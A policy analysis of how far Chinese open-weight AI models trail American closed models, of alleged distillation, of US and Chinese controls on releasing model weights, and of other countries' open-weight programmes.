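The usual measure of the lag is the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this measure to an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on that index against 51 for GLM-5.2. So the lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large, if closed models have just improved quickly.

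Epoch reported an average lag of three months in October 2025, and four months for the period since January 2026. It put the average difference in score at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, but the best score among closed models rose by most of that amount between November 2025 and February 2026. A gap of 8 points can therefore represent very different lengths of time.

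The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Epoch's error ranges are about 148 to 159 for K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the true lag could be several months longer or shorter.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. In CAISI's version the students are models. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

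p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>).

CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five equally weighted fields. It then converted the models' abilities to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

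The results varied widely by subject. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics problems, about as well as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which tests a model's ability to rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so developers cannot have trained their models on its tasks. DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it selected, put V4 Pro level with American models only two months older. CAISI's figure is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, likewise found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warned that private tests may exaggerate it. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, some of which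 may serve them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running V4 Pro on servers it controlled.

CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as capable in cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

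CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the same department as BIS and evaluates Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to. But *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar lag in cyber ability, of four to seven months. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, and also ran the models in simulated networks where they had to carry out a long attack without help. GLM-5.2 did better on the short tasks.

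| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, as compiled by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

All five figures describe the same GLM-5.2 weights. They differ because the testers chose different tasks and could only measure the lag from the release date of a particular American model. AISI treated its network result as weaker evidence than the others because it came from fewer tests. GLM-5.2 may have stalled on the network test because it lacked hacking knowledge or because it could not follow a long plan, and the scores do not show which.

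It is unclear whether the lag is getting shorter. AISI measured a cyber lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. But Epoch's overall average lag rose slightly, and in October Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber.

An open model's capabilities matter more than the trend. Late in October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix before most users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 used the fix to work out how to attack browsers that did not yet have it. Kimi K3 had never produced a complete attack in the browser tests described earlier. When Moonshot released K3, a ban seemed likely to cause some delay, but three months later it would probably have come too late, at least for this kind of attack.

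These lags compare Chinese open models with American closed ones, so they measure the delay the United States could gain by banning the release of weights that companies have no plans to publish, such as those of OpenAI's best model. It is more realistic to compare Chinese open models with the weights that American companies do publish. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which has an ECI score of 140.8, on 5 August 2025. Alibaba had released Qwen3-235B, which scored 145.8, eleven days earlier, so a US ban on publishing gpt-oss would probably have caused no delay.

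### Who uses the Chinese models?

Many American companies use Chinese models. National Law Review reported that these models handled about 61% of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in mid-2026. It also reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had been downloaded more than one billion times, and estimated that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Qwen. According to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the three most used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

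OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. Its customers compare prices among many models, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as those that run downloaded weights on their own servers. The figures therefore omit the most loyal users of American models and some of the heaviest users of Chinese ones.

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on this use, after collecting documents and holding briefings with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. The committees made five findings:

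1. American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, and much of this use is hard to trace.
2. The companies choose them for cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models.
4. China deliberately distributes open weights to make other countries dependent on them, with state money and policy behind the effort.
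5. The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The two chairmen, both Republicans, had taken a position before they gathered the evidence. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the press release that opened the inquiry in April, already described the companies' choices as a threat to critical infrastructure. Representative John Moolenaar had also co-sponsored a bill to sanction Chinese companies for copying American models. The committees consulted American frontier developers, which compete with the Chinese ones, and put some of the evidence in a classified annex.

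The second finding is the best supported, because it comes from the companies that made the choice. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three said they chose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. The committees also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. But that figure exaggerates the saving for a company that doesn't need the best model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

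Uren considers the fifth finding vague because any AI system may have faults that tests miss. He notes that DoorDash already treats all output from its models as untrusted.

### Does Chinese progress depend on distillation?

A developer that distils a stronger model gets worked examples to train its own model on, which would otherwise have taken a lot of expert time or computing power to produce. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller versions. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that American developers' terms of use forbid customers from copying a leading model this way.

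US officials have accused several Chinese developers of distilling American models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". According to the House Homeland Security Committee, he said in July that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation. The FBI has accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The House committees also say federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from, to collect answers from American models.

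This is fairly good evidence that Chinese developers have distilled American models, but much weaker evidence that their progress depends on distillation. Neither Kratsios's statements nor the committees' findings include an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. Some of the evidence also comes from American developers who lose customers to those models.

Chinese labs also show signs of independent ability. DeepSeek said it trained R1 mainly by having the model attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones, which does not require a stronger model to copy. In a report calling for penalties on distillation, the House China committee also credited DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with concentrating on "lightweight, compute-efficient models".

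Kimi K3's uneven results don't show whether it was distilled from American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model was so far behind on building attacks. American developers try to block requests for such attacks, so anyone copying their models would collect few good examples. But a laboratory that worked alone with less computing power might have the same weakness. The length of the lag doesn't settle the question either. Distillation would produce a lag of several months, because a developer can't start copying a model until it has access to it, but a shortage of chips would also produce one.

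If the allegation is largely true, the United States has some influence over when Chinese developers can publish. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs six months to match an American model with distillation and nine months without it. If American companies block half of the distillation and the time saved also falls by half, the laboratory needs seven and a half months. The public then gets the capability six weeks later, even though no American developer was going to publish it.

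The actual gain could be smaller. The first examples a developer collects are probably the most useful, so blocking half of them may remove much less than half of the benefit. Also, once one Chinese laboratory has copied a capability and published its model's weights, every other laboratory can learn from those weights without contacting an American company.

To block copying, the government would have to restrict access to hosted models. The use of proxies and false accounts suggests that simply banning Chinese customers would not be enough. American companies might have to check the identity of customers everywhere, which would burden legitimate users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken the milder step of sharing information to detect distillation. The House committees also found that American data-labelling companies supply training data to Chinese developers, and the government could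 restrict that trade without affecting anyone's access to a model.

### What has the United States done about Chinese weights?

The US government has so far restricted its own use of one Chinese developer's models, but not private use. A Department of Homeland Security order, public since October 2026, bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The House committees want to ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contracts, and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

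A ban on DeepSeek does not stop government agencies from using other Chinese models. In September Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. An agency could also buy an American product such as Composer 2 without knowing that it is built on a Chinese model. Anyone can rename and adapt open weights, so officials would often have to rely on suppliers to disclose where a model came from.

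The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Under the plan, which Reuters reported in November, companies such as Airbnb would have to do so on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without a restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. It was not clear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

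Pressure of this kind may already be influencing some companies. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, makes the competing Grok models, so Cursor has another reason to switch.

A general ban on using the weights would be harder. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns that such a ban could conflict with the First Amendment because the weights are freely available online. Daniel Remler of CNAS says the administration may worry about harming start-ups that depend on the weights. Both analysts prefer procurement rules and published findings about security risks.

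The government could also punish the developers. In April the House China committee called on the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies that stole American technology through distillation could face sanctions. Officials had taken neither step when Reuters reported the disclosure plan in November.

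Z.ai's record suggests that putting a company on the Entity List might not achieve much. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, and has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, each probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out. The company also went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion. Still, Z.ai might have advanced faster with unrestricted access to American chips.

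None of these measures affects criminals. The House committees cite breaches at several South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A procurement rule in Washington would not have prevented those breaches. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not cover open models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

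The committees' main proposal is for the United States to compete through a national initiative to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This would in effect permit American developers to distil the closed models that Chinese developers allegedly copy without permission. Uren also thinks the United States should build up its own open-weight developers, because American companies will otherwise keep turning to Chinese models.

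This could make American companies less dependent on Chinese models, but it would not stop powerful weights from becoming public. If the initiative produced better models than China's, people everywhere could get those capabilities sooner, and Chinese laboratories could train on the models without using proxies or false accounts.

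## Is China starting to control the release of its own models?

Chinese developers must now register with the government before exporting certain advanced AI technology. The government has also proposed requiring them to get a licence before publishing the weights of their largest models. It plans to grant these licences automatically, so the proposal would not stop open releases at first.

The commerce and science ministries made the proposal in Announcement 48 of 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies to China's technology export catalogue, which lists the technologies whose export is prohibited or requires a license. Of these 40, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the ministries want to prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and license exports of the other 17.

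The ministries have revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. An exporter cannot send prohibited technology abroad, needs a licence for restricted technology, and only has to file its contract for everything else. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide for Chinese AI companies that operate abroad, notes that a separate set of rules covers technology with civil and military uses. A developer may therefore have to check two lists, but Announcement 48 would change only the catalogue.

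### Which models the draft would cover

The draft classifies large models partly by the data used to train them and partly by their size and ability.

| Large model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Trained on China's "core data" and used to provide a service | Export prohibited |
| Trained on "important data" and used to provide a service | Licence needed, with some exclusions |
| Trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Licence needed for core technology |
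| Has at least two trillion parameters | Licence needed for core technology |
| Has "global leading" capability at the time of export | Licence needed for core technology |

Core data is the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. The class below it is important data, which China's cyberspace regulator broadly defines as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. A developer could break these rules by exporting weights even if the data itself never left China.

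The entry on important data has two exclusions. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and has not substantially improved core research capability in its field, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output. If officials measured the share in tokens, a developer with 30 trillion tokens of training data could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data.

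"Core technology" includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the model's architecture, and methods that make training or running the model more efficient. The January 2025 US rule covered far less.

Press accounts differ on how the conditions combine. According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the draft would restrict models that were trained on important data and also had either two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, a developer that avoided important data could publish a model of any size without a licence.

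This appears to be a mistake. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the announcement and its annex, describe computing power, size and capability as alternative tests. They treat important data as a separate entry, whose exclusions do not exempt a model from the entry on core technology. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) also states that a model needs to meet only one of the three tests. So a developer that used no sensitive data would still need a licence to export the weights of a three-trillion-parameter model.

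No released Chinese model would yet meet the computing-power threshold, which is the same as in the US rule. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold.

The size test would have an immediate effect. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The largest models from DeepSeek and Z.ai have around one trillion, so their next releases could exceed two trillion. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion. But developers could avoid the licence by limiting a model to 1.9 trillion.

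"Global leading" capability means ranking in the world's top ten in public evaluations. According to ChinaTalk, the ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or even how often people use the model, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. A cheap, popular model might therefore qualify even if many others are more capable.

It is less clear how the top-ten test would work for a new model. If a developer publishes the weights on the day it announces the model, nobody outside the company has yet ranked it. The test is easier to apply to a model that customers have already used through a hosted service.

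Some entries on cyberattacks could also affect open releases. The ministries propose to prohibit the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would require a licence for technology that finds software vulnerabilities above a set standard. These entries may be meant for specialised tools, but general-purpose models can increasingly do the same work, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. If officials applied the prohibition to such a model, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights at all.

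### What developers must do now

The prohibitions and licences are only proposals, but the duty to register took effect on 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue comes into force. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists four situations in which an exporter of any of the 40 technologies must register:

1. It transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
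2. It authorises someone abroad to use technology that is in China.
3. A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of the technology.
4. The commerce ministry specifically requires registration.

The third would cover a deal like Meta's attempted purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Exporters must also register transfers they had begun but not finished by 16 October.

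The exporter decides whether its technology is on the list. If it is, the exporter gives the ministry details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. According to National Law Review, this is only a filing, so the exporter does not have to wait for approval. The exporter still needs any licence required under older rules.

An open release doesn't fit this procedure well, because it has no single recipient, destination or price. It probably falls under the second situation, since the licence published with the weights authorises people abroad to use them. ChinaTalk also points out that the registration form covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases and sharing code within a group of companies.

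No earlier revision of the catalogue came with this kind of registration duty. According to ChinaTalk, the ministries added it because they want better information before they decide what to license. Officials will at least learn who is exporting which models, and under what terms.

### Three exceptions

The first exception covers technology that is already public, for example through an open release or an academic paper. It applies to all the AI entries, including the prohibited ones. Since nobody can recall published weights, the ministries would lose little by exempting them.

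But a developer could not use this exception for a first release, because the weights are not yet public when it prepares to upload them. It would need a licence if the weights met one of the tests. US export law is more permissive towards publishers, because BIS has long treated publishing unclassified technology as removing it from the controls.

The exception gives developers a reason to publish before the revised catalogue takes effect, as ChinaTalk notes, because anything published by then would remain free of control. The measure could therefore bring some Chinese releases forward, though it might delay later ones.

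The second exception covers access to a model without its core technology. In an interview published by CCTV News on 16 October, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls on large models would not apply to access through a programming interface (API), an app, a website or other online software. They would also not apply to "lightweight" models that run on a customer's own device, but the ministry has not defined "lightweight".

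China and the United States have thus started with different controls. The Chinese ministries propose to require licenses for transferring weights but not for hosted access, whereas the US Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions covered access to two hosted models and did not apply to open weights.

The third exception is the automatic licence, which would be available for open releases, data centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, chip manufacturing abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The spokesperson described it as "即报即出", roughly "export on filing". The state newspaper Global Times explained in English that exports could go ahead once the exporter had registered.

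Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technology. A model trained on core data would remain prohibited, regardless of how its developer wanted to release it. The ministries have not yet settled the procedure or the eligibility criteria. They have promised extra help with exports for joint work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but have not said what that help would be.

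### One model, three routes abroad

Suppose a company in Beijing has trained a model with three trillion parameters without using sensitive data. The rules that apply depend on how the company takes the model abroad.

| What the company does | Since 16 October 2026 | If the draft takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Register first | Licence needed, but automatic |
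| Licenses the weights privately to a company in Munich | Register first | Ordinary export licence needed |
| Puts the weights on a cloud service in Frankfurt | Unclear | Licence needed, perhaps automatic |

To release a model openly, the company would apply for the automatic licence and upload the weights. Once the weights were public, no one, including the company, would need permission to send them abroad. The company's unpublished training code and checkpoints would remain restricted.

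Under a private licence, the Munich company would receive the same file, but the Beijing company would have to go through the full procedure. Under the existing rules for restricted technology, an exporter must obtain a letter of intent from the government before serious negotiations, and then an export licence. The rules would apply even though the Beijing company keeps the intellectual property, because its customer would be able to run the model independently.

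Like the January 2025 US rule, the draft would make it easier to publish weights than to send them to one customer. If officials refused the ordinary licence, the developer could publish the weights under the automatic one, and the Munich company could download them. The ordinary licence would therefore matter mainly to developers who want to sell their weights and keep them secret from everyone else.

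Under the draft, a company that moved weights from Beijing to Frankfurt would be exporting them, even if it kept control of them and its customers received only the model's answers. The commerce ministry would allow an automatic licence for a company's "own" overseas cloud, where it considers the risks relatively controllable. It is unclear whether servers rented from a provider such as Amazon would qualify. The company would need no licence to serve German customers from a data centre in China.

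The current registration duty is hard to apply to a company's own cloud. When a company moves its weights to its own servers, there is no sale, license or change of ownership. It may not have to register unless it uses a foreign subsidiary, which might count as a separate party.

These rules would favour open releases and services hosted in China over private deals. That suits developers such as DeepSeek, which already publish their weights. They would burden a Chinese developer that wanted to keep its weights closed but install them in the data centres of foreign banks or governments.

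### Registration in practice

Within a week, state media reported that registration had not stopped open releases. According to ITHome, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster, wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and licences for use abroad.

The claim is plausible because registration is only a filing, but the government had a reason to publicise it. Foreign commentators had been asking whether China was about to restrict exports of its models. Yuyuan Tantian answered that the revision was meant to set clear limits for strategically important technology, not simply to restrict AI exports. According to UDN's *大陸兩大AI模型 開放海外授權*, shares in MiniMax rose by almost 17% that Friday and shares in Z.ai by more than 8%, after months of volatile trading and falling prices.

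ChinaTalk's list of models above two trillion parameters included none from DeepSeek or MiniMax. The two companies may have registered because of the top-ten test or another entry, or to be safe. Two quick filings are weak evidence of how officials would handle licence applications.

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by the end of the month, so the registration duty continued. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), posted on 20 November, says that both the list of technologies and the activities that exporters must register are unsettled.

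Chinese organisations were still publishing weights. On 29 November, unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reported that the state-owned company China Telecom had trained an open-weight model on 8,192 Huawei chips. The model has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active at a time. By the approximation used earlier, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have required about 980 trillion training tokens, far more than developers normally use. The draft would therefore probably cover this model only if it ranked in a global top ten or China Telecom had trained it on sensitive data.

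### What does Beijing want?

The commerce ministry says it made the revision for security reasons. Its spokesperson warned that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

Concern about misuse explains the entries on malicious code and sensitive data well, but not why the ministries would automatically license the publication of the most capable general models. If misuse were the main concern with large models, the draft should have been strictest about open releases, because anyone, including criminals, can download open weights, while a Munich company that receives a private copy can at least promise to guard it.

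The entries on large models make more sense as protection for technical know-how. ChinaTalk classifies them this way, along with the entries on chip design and computing clusters. In recent years the ministries have used the catalogue mainly for industries that China dominates, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary that supports the measure, describes China as moving from fearing foreign restrictions to guarding its own valuable assets.

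Open weights reveal some know-how, including a model's architecture, but developers can keep their training code, data preparation and intermediate checkpoints secret. The draft would stop a foreign company from buying these without permission, while Chinese developers could still attract users by giving away the finished weights. Controls on know-how can therefore coexist with open releases, though not perfectly.

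In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. The ministries may have wanted to serve both aims, and given each more weight in different entries.

A third possibility is that the government wants the power to stop releases later, or to threaten to do so. HK01 presents the revision as bargaining leverage against US chip controls. China has used the catalogue in a dispute with Washington before. The Straits Times reports that China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US business to an American buyer.

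The evidence for this intention is mostly indirect, but the draft would create the power either way. Once developers need a licence to publish a model, officials can delay or refuse it, or narrow the criteria for automatic approval. Under the January 2025 framework, by contrast, BIS would have had to write a new rule before it could control open weights. Chinese officials might use their power if an open model caused serious harm within China, if developers got so far ahead that their weights seemed too valuable to give away, or if the United States offered something in return.

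The procedure for automatic licences will be better evidence of whether China is starting to control releases than the ministries' general statements. If the final rules require officials to issue a licence as soon as a developer files, the government will learn about each open release but have little power to prevent it. If officials may examine the model's capabilities first, they can hold back a release before anyone can download the weights.

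## Which other governments promote open weights, and why?

France, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland, South Korea and India all host or fund developers that publish weights, and the United States promotes open models alongside its export controls. Most of these governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers. Of these countries, only the United States has a developer that could publish frontier-level weights today.

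### Motives

The most common motive is fear of losing access to foreign AI. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that Imanol Schlag, who helps lead Switzerland's Apertus project, told a Zurich conference that nobody can guarantee this access. It cites the American order against Anthropic in June 2026 as the prominent example.

A government that paid for a closed model and kept the file on its own servers would be just as safe from a foreign cut-off as one that published its model. The Indian Express's *Sarvam releases open-weight models debuted at AI Summit* (2026) reports that some observers doubt whether a model is "sovereign" if anyone in the world may modify and distribute it. But a government that wants thousands of companies and public bodies to run a model on their own machines has to give them the file, and publishing it is the cheapest way to do so.

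Influence abroad is a better reason to publish weights. The United Arab Emirates wants to be a global AI hub, and foreign developers are more likely to build on a model they can download. China has a similar aim. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee note that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

Open weights also suit companies that cannot beat the best closed models. According to heise's *Mistral AI*, the French developer Mistral mainly targets customers who care more about European control of their data, low prices and running their own servers than about the highest test scores.

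A final motive is that foreign developers may neglect a country's languages. The Indian company Sarvam built its tokeniser, which splits text into fragments for the model, to handle 22 Indian languages in 12 scripts, according to CIOL's *Sarvam Launches Open-Weight AI Models Built For Multilingual India*. In the Emirates, the state's Technology Innovation Institute has trained an Arabic version of its open Falcon models, and this version tops a ranking for Arabic, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*. Researchers also want models whose training they can inspect and repeat. A fairly small model can serve both purposes, so these motives give a government little reason to pay for a frontier model.

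### France

Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, about three weeks after first offering the model through its own service. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has about one trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. Mistral says the model scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, but lower than the best Chinese ones. If so, Mistral has overtaken American developers in open weights but remains behind their closed models.

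In September Mistral raised €3 billion from investors led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Earlier in the year it arranged an $830 million loan for a data centre near Paris. Its licence lets anyone adapt the model and use it commercially, but protects Mistral's revenue by requiring a company that wants to sell the model as a hosted service to buy a separate licence.

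In Mistral's own tests, the model refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. Those refusals offer limited protection once the weights are public. The House committees estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and Mistral's may be no harder to remove.

### The United Arab Emirates

In September 2026 MBZUAI, a state university in Abu Dhabi, released six models called K2 Horizon. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and all six carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The university also published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* contrasts this with Chinese developers who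 publish little beyond the weights.

The Emirates have become less dependent on Chinese models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built its first K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen (National Law Review). For the second edition, launched in January 2026, it used its own base model (WAM, *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition*, 2026).

K2 Horizon's distance from the frontier is uncertain because the performance claims come from the university, which compares the largest model with other open-weight models but not with the best closed ones. If that model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the figure assumed earlier for Kimi K3, its training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly as many as DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. The Emirates could train much larger models in future. The National's *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest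 'fully open' models* (2026) mentions a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, but the campus is a joint project with the United States, which supplies the chips and could object to what the Emirates publish.

### Switzerland

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre develop Apertus, which comes in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages and, like MBZUAI, publish the data and methods (Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*). *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports more than four million downloads in its first year, but also weaknesses on key tasks that make it less competitive.

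The team is now training Apertus 2.0 on thousands of chips in Lugano and plans to release it in early 2027. Schlag says it is the largest model they can train on their own infrastructure, so it will show roughly how capable a model a small country can build with a public supercomputer.

### South Korea

South Korea has the most demanding programme of the five, and has already had to lower its ambitions. In June 2025 the government began a competition to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The competition started with five teams. Officials dropped the internet company Naver in the first round because it had adapted foreign models instead of training from scratch, as the rules required (The Korea Herald, *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign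 AI project*).

LG's K-Exaone did best in that round. In January 2026 it ranked seventh on Artificial Analysis' list of the world's open-weight models, and the other models in the top ten were six Chinese and three American ones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026). Another contestant, SK Telecom, has since built a model with 688 billion parameters (안 and 서, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*, 2026).

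But the contestants fell further behind the frontier. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that the project now aimed to bring their models closer to the open-weight models people use worldwide. The government will choose two winners in February 2027. It has set aside another 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a separate frontier programme from March, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

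That money may or may not make South Korea a serious holdout. Bae justified the new programme partly as a response to cyber threats, and a government that builds a model for that purpose has some reason to keep its weights secret.

### India

India has spread its AI funding across many projects. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees, including 46 billion for computing power and 20 billion for models, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. By June 2026 the shared pool had more than 45,000 chips. If they all matched the chips in the Zurich example and worked on a single job, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under a month. In practice, the government has approved 15 suppliers of computing power and subsidised 237 projects, as ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute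 Projects* (2026) reports.

The results are correspondingly modest. In March 2026 Sarvam published models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, trained on chips from the programme. Sarvam says the larger one roughly matches OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which was seven months older. In November the government presented EKA-1, which has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. Those figures imply at most 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, about 1% of the threshold in the 2025 US rule.

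Sarvam has announced a model with more than a trillion parameters (Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). It also plans to host other developers' open-weight models, including several from China. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame the Indian government for backing a few favoured companies without building the industry around them.

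### The United States

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the United States to have leading open models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research. It let developers decide whether to publish their models and proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. The plan did not conflict with the unenforced January 2025 rule, which exempted published weights.

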